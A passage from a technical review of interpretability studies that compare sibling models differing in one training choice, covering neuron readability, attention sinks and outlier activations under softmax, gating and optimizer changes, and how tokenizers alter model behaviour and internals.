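| GeLU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% | about 150 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% | about 170 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% | about 100 |

ReLU has by far the lowest share of clean neurons but by far the highest number of them. The other functions concentrate their computation in a few hundred neurons, which raises the share. Rating a random sample of neurons, as the SoLU study did, measures only the share, so a treatment that changes how many neurons a network uses can change the result even if the number of readable neurons stays the same.

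Results varied little between runs, so seed noise can't explain the main contrast. But the gated networks had as many neurons as the others and therefore more parameters. The test was also stricter for them, because a neuron's two weight vectors had to point at the same cluster.

In a different task, gating had the opposite effect. Smithline and Mascioli (*Sparsity Moves Computation*, 2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks tend to solve this problem with waves of different frequencies, and in ungated models many neurons respond mainly to one frequency. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for 0.34 of its response without gating and 0.17 with it, although both kinds of model solved the task almost perfectly. Probes could still recover the answer from the whole layer, and the wave patterns reappeared along directions that combined many neurons.

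The gated models thus held the structure in rotated form. With five seeds, though, the difference between gated and ungated models is only about two standard errors. The gated blocks also had no bias terms and had fewer neurons, to keep the parameter count equal. Swapping GeLU for SiLU, a similar smooth function, made no material difference, so in these models gating mattered more than the choice of smooth function.

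### When feed-forward design changes attention

Changing the feed-forward block can also shift computation to other parts of the model. Smithline and Mascioli compared ordinary blocks with mixture-of-experts blocks, which contain several smaller networks (experts) and a router that sends each token to one of them. Both kinds had the same total number of parameters. They trained the models to add 7 to three-digit numbers, which requires carrying digits, and then set the feed-forward block's output to zero. The ordinary models still got 12% of digits right, while the mixture-of-experts models got 44%. Across five seeds, this gap is about five standard errors.

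Further siblings helped to find the cause:

| Feed-forward block | Digits correct without it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% |
| Ordinary, but as narrow as one expert | 24% |
| Four experts, one per token | 44% |
| Four experts, random fixed router | 49% |
| Four experts, two per token | 19% |

Narrowing the block accounts for about 12 of the 32 points. Most of the rest seems to come from dividing tokens among experts, even at random, so the shift to attention doesn't require a learned router. Letting each token use two experts removed most of the effect. Smithline and Mascioli suggest that training shifts work into attention when each token can use less of the feed-forward block.

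The shift also depends on whether attention can solve the task. In modular addition, which attention can't solve alone, mixture-of-experts models kept only 7.5% accuracy without the feed-forward block, and in a counting task they did no better than ordinary ones. These are tiny models on artificial problems, and the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But any study that rates only feed-forward neurons could miss such a shift. If a treatment makes those neurons more readable, the harder computation may have moved to attention.

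### The retraining of InceptionV1

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the original case for superposition in InceptionV1, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the network. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it, but that 99–100% were after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

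This looks like a much larger effect than SoLU's, but the comparison changes more than one thing. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the changes as ordinary improvements that developers made to help deep layers learn. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, gives ConvNeXt as an example of the modern designs that reach 99%. ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in its residual connections, normalisation and activation function, among other things. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the activation function. Showing that would require sibling models that add one change at a time.

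The tools for reading neurons changed too. Older methods generate an image that excites a neuron as much as possible. According to 高, these images often picked up fur and whiskers because the training set contains so many animals. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network along the same paths as real ones, and also examined what suppresses each neuron most. With these new tools, even the original InceptionV1 looks much more readable than it did in the early estimate, which counted only about 5% of the neurons in its last layer as readable.

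The fair baseline is therefore the original architecture, retrained and examined with the new tools. Cammarata retrained it and found that its deep layers were still messy. This suggests that architecture does have an effect, but a smaller one than the jump from 5% to 99% implies. A blinded rating like Elhage and colleagues', with neurons from both networks mixed together, would show how much smaller the effect is.

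### Does this count against superposition?

Cammarata's case rests partly on reinterpreting old examples. The neuron for cats and cars turns out to detect V shapes, including jets of water and the pointed faces of foxes, while round objects suppress it. Elhage and colleagues had already written in 2022 that they couldn't rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they thought unrelated features were the simpler explanation.

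In another classic example, the network seemed to be storing a car feature across its dog neurons. Under the new interpretation, those neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination thought to represent cars, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

Experiments on size provide a more direct test. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, neurons in smaller networks should respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found readable neurons throughout. In the smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type. 高 describes a more extreme case in which the team cut 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All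 ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings, combining the work of ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

That result is hard to reconcile with a network that combines unrelated features whenever space is limited. But superposition only helps with features that rarely occur together, and curves and circles appear in most photographs, so the hypothesis doesn't predict the most mixing in an early layer. Rare features in deep layers would be a harder test, and the 300-fold range of sizes comes closer to that.

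Cammarata explains most remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new branches from its existing meaning. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though the first and last meanings look unrelated. Checkpoints could test this idea, which predicts that the meanings should appear one after another, each closely related to an earlier one. However, a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts afterwards. Applying the same procedure to random combinations of neurons would show how often that happens.

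### The dispute over language models

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports several dismissive early replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings is currently understood, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

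The most contested claims concern language models, for which Cammarata offers no matched pair. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, so a neuron with a different meaning at each end counts as two clean units. Cammarata notes that the figures also depend on the threshold for weak activations. In 2023, an earlier project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the model, the tools and the definition have all changed since, and any of them could account for the rise.

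Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests neurons by their effects. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons studied had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

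Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a way both sides could be partly right. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output on a given occasion, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who rates neurons by the passages that activate them would probably call this neuron polysemantic, but someone who rates them by their output would not.

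Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect networks to overlap features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, which would leave the neurons clean. The argument is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, readable neurons would be weak evidence about the residual stream, where most sparse autoencoders are used.

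The critique *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's measurement to 23 open models, counting how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one prediction of the largest model might therefore mean reading about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest, however clear each one is.

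Expert neurons look selective partly because they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. In the same study, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The sorting of tokens therefore explained much of the neurons' apparent clarity in those models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may behave differently, because its routing depends much less on the input token.

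The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts written to defeat safety training. Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour on ordinary passages may fail on these inputs, where an unexpected response would matter most.

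## Which training choices cause attention sinks and outlier activations?

Attention sinks and outlier activations are easier to study than the readability of neurons because a program can measure them directly. Several groups have trained sibling models to find out what causes sinks and outliers.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of a head's attention regardless of its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% did on random strings of tokens.

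Outlier activations are values in a few residual-stream coordinates that are far larger than the rest. Some, called massive activations, appear on only a few tokens, typically including the first, and can exceed 1,000. Others, called persistent outliers, appear in the same coordinates on nearly every token. Both make it harder to store activations in low precision, because a few huge values use up the available range.

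Researchers have proposed several explanations, each of which predicts what should make the effect disappear:

| Effect | Suspected cause | Reasoning | Sibling that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks | Softmax normalisation | Attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant | Weights with no fixed total |
| Sinks | Positional encoding | It marks the first position as special | No positional encoding |
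| Sinks | Massive activations | They make the first token easy to pick out | A design that keeps activations small |
| Outliers | LayerNorm | It scales each coordinate separately | Normalisation with a single scale |
| Outliers | Numerical precision | Rounding errors grow when large and small values mix | Training with rotated coordinates |
| Outliers | Adam | It scales each weight's update separately | An optimizer that doesn't |
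| Outliers | A need for rescaling | One huge coordinate shrinks the others during normalisation | A gate that does the rescaling |

### Removing softmax normalisation

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, changing one part of the recipe at a time. In the default model, 18.2% of heads had a sink. The sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

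Most changes affected how common sinks were without eliminating them. The share was 20.4% without positional encoding, 13.5% with normalisation moved to after each block, and 41.1% with weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5. Batch size made no difference. Sinks disappeared when the model was trained on the same small dataset throughout, or when weight decay was so strong that the model learned little.

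The training data influenced where the sink formed. When Gu and colleagues randomised the first two tokens of every training sequence, the sink mostly moved to the second token. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink moved to that token.

To see why softmax might matter, write a head's output at position i as

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

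where sᵢⱼ is the score for token j and vⱼ is its value vector, the information it contributes. The weights aᵢⱼ always add up to 1, so the head can't simply ignore every token. But if it gives 0.9 of its attention to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, only a tenth is left for the others, and the output shrinks accordingly. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are indeed much shorter than those of other tokens.

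If that is what sinks do, a substitute for the first token should work too. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key, which can attract attention, and fixed its value vector at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73.3% of heads, and no head had one on the first token. When they replaced the zero vector with progressively longer ones, fewer heads had a sink on the extra key. At the greatest length in one series, only 1.5% did, and 25.9% had one on the first token.

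Gu and colleagues then replaced the exponential function with a sigmoid. When the model still divided each score by the total, 30.2% of heads had a sink. Without that division, 0.4% did, and validation loss was 3.70, compared with 3.73 for the default. The sigmoid model that kept the division separates the effect of changing the function from the effect of removing normalisation, much like the LayerNorm control in the SoLU study. At 1 billion parameters, removing normalisation reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised loss from 3.07 to 3.10. Because the unnormalised scores have no fixed total, Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum only when measuring sinks.

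Each setting has one reported figure, so a gap such as 18.2% against 20.4% may be seed noise. The drop to 0.4% is much harder to explain as noise, because siblings that kept softmax but had different positional encodings, different normalisation placement or moderate weight decay all stayed above 13%.

### Giving heads a gate

If sinks let a head reduce its own output, a head with another way to do so shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models and with mixture-of-experts models of 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token. They multiplied the output Y of each head by a gate,

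Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where X is the current token's normalised vector, W holds learned weights, σ is the sigmoid and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A gate value near zero silences that part of the output.

In the larger models, average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar gates in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. It measured the share of heads with a sink rather than average attention to the first token, so the near match between the two baselines is a coincidence.

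| Gate | Attention to first token (Qiu and colleagues) | Heads with a sink (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Separate value for each coordinate | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Fixed, whatever the input | 36.4% | 42.2% |

Both groups found that the gate works best when it responds to the current input and differs between heads. The added parameters can't explain the result. Qiu and colleagues trained a sibling whose gate had as many parameters but could only take values between 0.5 and 1, so it could never close. Attention to the first token stayed at 45.1% in that model.

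### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Massive activations and sinks often occur on the same token, and Sun and colleagues explain how the activations can help produce the sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention processes it in much the same way in every text. An early feed-forward block then adds huge values to a few of its coordinates. The next layer normalises the vector by dividing it by its length, which those values dominate, so everything specific to the token shrinks. The result is nearly the same vector every time, so heads can easily learn to attend to it.

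The sibling models show that sinks can form without this mechanism. Adding a second normalisation step at the output of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Replacing normalisation with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, reduced the largest activation to 153, while the share of heads with sinks rose to 61.0%. When Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead of the head's output, massive activations fell by almost 90%, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention.

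Massive activations can also grow while sinks become rarer. Sun and colleagues trained a model with the usual context of 4,096 tokens but excluded its predictions at the first 1,024 positions from the loss. Only 13.0% of its heads had a sink, yet its largest activation was about ten times the baseline's. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads make local predictions by letting them ignore distant text.

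### Why special coordinates need an explanation

Persistent outliers are large values that line up with individual coordinates, and the architecture alone doesn't explain why. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, so nothing in the architecture favors one set of axes. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

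In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2023, however, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached values above 6 in absolute size. To avoid relying on a cutoff, they also measured kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis(x) = mean[(xᵢ − x̄)⁴] / (mean[(xᵢ − x̄)²])²

Here xᵢ are the coordinates of one token's activation vector and x̄ is their average. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding one coordinate of 20 to 999 normally distributed ones with a standard deviation of 1 raises the kurtosis to about 83. Rotating the vector at random spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

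Elhage and colleagues then tested LayerNorm, one of the suspected causes, by training a sibling whose normalisation step treats all directions equally. This step does not subtract the mean and has a single learned scale. The sibling's loss matched the baseline's, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm was not necessary for the outliers.

One experiment tested the role of numerical precision by training two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models could represent the same functions as models without the rotations, but the stream's coordinates no longer lined up with those of the weights. If the model needed special coordinates to limit rounding errors, the rotations should have increased its loss, but loss was essentially unchanged.

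The kurtosis of the residual stream fell to almost exactly 3 in both models. In the model that used the same rotation everywhere, heavy tails reappeared when the researchers measured activations along the layers' own axes. The outliers lined up with the axes in which the optimizer stored and updated the weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that Adam caused them, but only by elimination, since they had not trained a model without it.

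### Replacing Adam

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. Suppose two weights have gradients of 4 and 1. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes them in the ratio 4 to 1, but Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves straight along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike SGD's.

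Muon, a newer optimizer, doesn't depend on the axes either. It factors the whole update to a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ stretches each direction by a different amount. It then makes all the stretches equal, which leaves UVᵀ. Rotating the original update only rotates the result, so models trained with SGD or Muon should have no special coordinates unless something else creates them.

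*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up to the work by Elhage and colleagues, tests directly whether Adam causes the outliers. It reproduced them in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, and they disappeared when SGD replaced Adam. But SGD usually trains transformers less effectively, so the comparison is most convincing between checkpoints with equal loss.

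Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at a much larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with Muon, a single normalisation scale and an extra learned projection of the embeddings. They report an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. When both were stored in four-bit precision, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks and an Adam-trained model averaged 26.5.

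This treatment combines multiple changes, but the project's code page, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), lists sibling models that help separate their effects. Among models trained on 100 billion tokens, the one trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56, and the one that changed only the optimizer, to Muon, had 361.35. Changing the optimizer therefore had a large effect but left substantial outliers.

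Other work suggests that it matters when the optimizer is changed. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that activations were much more concentrated in a few coordinates after training with AdamW, a common version of Adam, than after training with Muon. But when *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) trained existing models on eight tasks with Adam or Muon, the differences in kurtosis were small. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and nearly equal on the other two. The models' coordinates were probably already largely settled before this further training.

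### Why the causal evidence is unusually strong

These studies tested predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Kurtosis had to fall to 3, and the sink had to move to a substitute key, then leave it as that key's value vector grew. Elhage and colleagues had also suggested Adam as a cause before anyone tested it directly. Searching many internal measures for any difference between two siblings is much more likely to turn one up by chance.

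Different groups also tested the same kinds of change in separate models. Two groups added gates, in models with 7 and 15 billion parameters, and two replaced Adam, in models with 12 million and 1.4 billion. The effects were often tenfold or larger, so they are unlikely to come from random seed variation, although the main comparisons give only one figure per setting. Smaller effects are less certain, such as the difference Sun and colleagues found between GeLU (sinks in 69.3% of heads) and SwiGLU (46.0%).

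### Do sinks and outliers serve a function?

The gated models predict text at least as well as their siblings, so language modelling doesn't seem to require sinks. Removing sinks doesn't necessarily hurt performance on long texts either. Qiu and colleagues found that models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context ability. After they extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model scored 31.7.

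Yet *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks whose correct output depends on a trigger. These positions are compatible if a model just needs a way to switch heads off. A sink may be the only way to do that with ordinary softmax attention, but adding a gate provides another.

Papers also disagree about whether models need extreme outliers. *S2D* (2026) treats their size as a preventable by-product of Adam. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers are useful because a huge coordinate lets the model shrink all the others during normalisation. In 2-billion-parameter siblings, capping activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 slightly raised the loss. Capping also normally blocks the gradient for values above the limit,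 which may have caused some of the damage. *TWEO* instead added a training penalty on large values. This reduced outliers from above 10,000 to below 20, and the model performed about as well as a baseline trained in higher precision.

Two groups got different results with Dynamic Tanh, in which no coordinate can shrink the others. Sun and colleagues saw no drop in quality, but in the 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues, loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter baseline used a rate about 14 times higher than Sun and colleagues' baseline, and their Dynamic Tanh version diverged until they lowered the rate to about an eighth of their baseline's. Rescaling may matter mainly when the learning rate is high.

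### One cause or several?

If removing one cause makes an effect disappear, that cause was necessary in that training recipe, but others may have been necessary too. Softmax normalisation, for example, isn't enough on its own to produce many sinks. When Sun and colleagues kept softmax but cut each head from 128 dimensions to 8, only 4.1% of heads had a sink. Those models also predicted text less well, but training without the loss on early positions made sinks much rarer and didn't worsen perplexity.

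A training choice may contribute to outliers even if they persist after it is removed. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers after giving normalisation a single scale, but they were using Adam. Park and colleagues' Muon-only model also had outliers, but it kept a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate. The outliers almost vanished only when Park and colleagues changed the optimiser, the normalisation scales and the embeddings together. Adam and separate scales may each be enough to create some outliers, in which case removing only one would not eliminate them.

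Adding a component that suppresses outliers gives weaker evidence about their origin. Qiu and colleagues added gates to attention and normalisation in their 2-billion-parameter model while still using Adam, and the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 430. This fits the view that models use outliers for rescaling, but it doesn't rule out Adam as a cause, because the gates could remove the need for large values while Adam still determined which coordinates held them.

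Kurtosis only detects large values that line up with coordinates, so it can't settle that question. A Muon-trained model could still have one very large direction spread across hundreds of coordinates, and that direction would rescale the other directions just as well. Researchers could check by measuring what share of the activations' total size lies along their largest direction. Eight sibling models would cover every combination of Adam or Muon, separate or single scales, and gates or no gates. Repeating the set with several seeds would show which causes act alone and which depend on one another.

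## What does changing the tokenizer change inside a model?

Replacing the optimizer or the softmax can leave the training text unchanged, but a new tokenizer changes what the model receives, what it has to predict and how much text it processes. This makes it harder to tell which change caused a difference between siblings. Most studies of tokenizer siblings have tested their behaviour, and only a few have examined their internals.

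Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words usually end up as one token, while rarer words stay split into pieces called subwords. A byte-level model skips the merging and reads every byte separately.

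### A compound treatment

Suppose a researcher trains two sibling models on 100 billion tokens each. Tokenizer A averages 4 bytes of text per token, while tokenizer B, which has a larger vocabulary, averages 5.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Text seen in 100 billion tokens | 400 GB | 500 GB |
| Text in a context of 2,000 tokens | 8,000 bytes | 10,000 bytes |
| Tokens needed for 400 GB | 100 billion | 80 billion |
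| Loss per token, if both lose 0.7 nats per byte | 2.8 nats | 3.5 nats |

Model B trains on 25% more text, and its attention reaches 25% further back in the text. Giving both models the same text would remove the first difference but leave B with a fifth fewer training steps. The last row describes two models that predict text equally well (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). B's loss per token is higher only because each of its predictions covers more text. B also needs a larger embedding table and has more tokens to choose from at every step.

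Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tried to separate these changes by adding them one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. They imitated the faster progress through the text by merging every four bytes into one position for the first 50,000 steps. This let the model cover four times as much text for the same compute, and its loss stayed clearly lower after it went back to single bytes. Marking where subwords begin also helped, even after they removed the marks. Marking where subwords end helped more while the marks were present, but this was partly because those marks reveal information about the next byte.

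The other changes had less effect on the loss. Adding 70 million embedding parameters, about as many as a 35,000-token vocabulary needs, lowered it only slightly, and training the model to predict whole subwords raised it. Gigant and colleagues measured only loss, so a change that hardly affected it could still have altered the model's internals.

### TokSuite

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) trained fourteen models with tokenizers from existing models, such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens to about 256,000. Every model has about a billion parameters outside the embeddings and was trained for 100,000 steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens, on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

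The models also share their starting weights, although their embedding tables differ in size. Altıntaş and colleagues combined all fourteen vocabularies into one "super vocabulary" and drew a random starting vector for each entry. Each model then copied the vectors for its own tokens, so two models whose tokenizers both contain "dog" start with the same vector for it. The remaining layers start identical across models.

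This removes one source of noise but doesn't make the finished models comparable neuron by neuron. The two 2.8B Pythia models apparently shared their starting weights too, but soon diverged. The TokSuite models receive different sequences of tokens from the first batch.

To test robustness, Altıntaş and colleagues wrote easy multiple-choice questions and had native speakers alter them with typing errors, missing accents, romanised spelling and other changes. They measured the relative drop in accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 72%, for example, has a drop of 0.20. Six of the fourteen models show the range:

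| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text seen | Accuracy on original questions | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 76% | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 100 GB | 80% | 0.22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 GB | 84% | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 86% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 87% | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 85% | 0.27 |

TokenMonster did best despite having a small vocabulary built only from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it helps to limit the number of ways a word can be split. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" after a space, but TokenMonster doesn't. Its model also started from the lowest accuracy, however. A relative drop of 0.17 from 76% leaves about 63%, and a relative drop of 0.26 from Llama 3.2's 87% leaves about 64%. These figures are rough because the two averages weight the question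 types differently, but they suggest that TokenMonster's model was no more accurate than Llama 3.2's on altered text, despite its smaller drop.

The order of the other models is uncertain. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version from three sets of starting weights, keeping the data order fixed, and got average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The average drops for all thirteen tokenizers other than TokenMonster are between 0.22 and 0.27, so starting weights alone could account for much of their ranking.

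Altıntaş and colleagues also retrained four of the models on identical text instead of an equal number of tokens. The average drop for Comma rose from 0.22 to 0.24, while those for Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 fell from 0.26 to between 0.23 and 0.25. They conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. That is fair for the general level of robustness, but Comma's lead over the other three disappeared.

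Some larger differences have a known cause. When the questions used decorative Unicode letters, the average drop was 0.53, but XGLM's was 0.11. Its tokenizer converts many such letters to ordinary ones before the model receives them, so the model didn't have to learn anything about them. All the TokSuite results concern behaviour only.

### Do any tokenizer features predict performance?

TokSuite's tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text, and treatment of numbers and spaces, all at once. To find out which differences matter, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested whether 29 tokenizer features predict performance across 159 models. These were the 14 TokSuite models, 45 English models from an earlier suite, and 100 matched models of their own, called VISTA. The VISTA models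 have 130 or 350 million parameters and cover five languages. Within each language and model size, they differ in vocabulary size and in the algorithm that built the vocabulary, BPE or Unigram.

The choice of tokenizer changed average scores in TokSuite by up to 4.5 percentage points. But the tokenizer feature with the strongest overall correlation with scores, the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space, had a correlation of only 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. Almost every feature had a moderate positive correlation with scores on one task and a moderate negative correlation with scores on another. After accounting for model size, Lopardo and colleagues found that no feature explained more than another 1.5% of the variation.

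Strong correlations within one suite of models didn't hold in another. One new feature measures whether tokens look like natural units, with characters that belong together and clear edges. Among the TokSuite models, its correlation with English performance was −0.85, the opposite direction from what Lopardo and colleagues had predicted. In VISTA, it had no consistent relationship with performance.

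Even VISTA doesn't completely isolate the effect of vocabulary size. Among its 350-million-parameter English models, those with larger vocabularies scored better (a correlation of 0.93), but their embedding tables were also larger, ranging from 17 million to 201 million parameters. In TokSuite, total model size ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because of vocabulary alone. Like the TokSuite tests, VISTA measured only behaviour.

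### Subwords just above and below the cutoff

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, compared subwords within one model so that they didn't have to train a sibling for every tokenizer. They asked how much more probability a model gives to the characters of "hello" if "hello" has its own token than if the tokenizer splits it into "he" and "llo".

Comparing all words inside the vocabulary with all words outside it would be misleading, since the words inside are more common. But BPE adds subwords one at a time, which ranks them, and those on either side of the vocabulary cutoff are about equally common. A method called regression discontinuity estimates the jump at that point:

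ψ = lim(k→K⁻) E[Y | k] − lim(k→K⁺) E[Y | k]

Here k is a subword's rank, K is the cutoff, and Y is the log-probability the model gives to the subword's characters, averaged over the contexts in which they appear. The first limit approaches the cutoff from inside the vocabulary and the second from outside. Few subwords lie right at the cutoff, so Lesci and colleagues used a window of 5,000 around it and fitted

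Y = a + bk + ψW,

where W is 1 for subwords in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The line a + bk captures the gradual change with rank, which leaves ψ as the jump.

The method assumes that without the cutoff, the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank. This assumption is plausible because developers fix the vocabulary size in advance, usually at a round number. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenizers and models, since developers rarely publish which subwords would have been added next.

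In a model with 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, the average log-probability was −7.72 for subwords just inside the cutoff and −10.60 for those just outside. This difference of 2.88 nats means that having a token made the same characters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable for windows of fewer than 500 subwords but settled with at least 1,000 on each side.

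Some effect is inevitable at the start of training. An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability, so the log-probability of a two-token word starts about 10.4 nats (ln 32,000) below that of a one-token word. A perfect model would show no effect. The estimated effect fell sharply by step 2,000 but then grew slowly for the rest of training, even as the model improved.

The main weakness of this design is that the words being compared share one model's weights. Giving "hello" a token removes its "he" and "llo" from the training text, so the model gets less practice with pieces that words outside the vocabulary still need. It may then predict those words less well than a sibling without the "hello" token would. König and colleagues regard this kind of interference as the characteristic problem of studies within a single training run. The estimate also applies only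 to adding or removing one entry near the cutoff, not to replacing the whole tokenizer. Lesci and colleagues measured only probabilities, but the same design would work for an internal outcome, such as the first layer at which a probe can identify the word.

### Inside models with different tokenizers

The most controlled study of internals is *Alignment without Transfer*, by von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026). They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, which kept the embedding tables the same size. They varied how many languages shared those entries (419, 20, 5 or 2). A tokenizer built for 419 languages has little room for German words, so it cuts them into more pieces.

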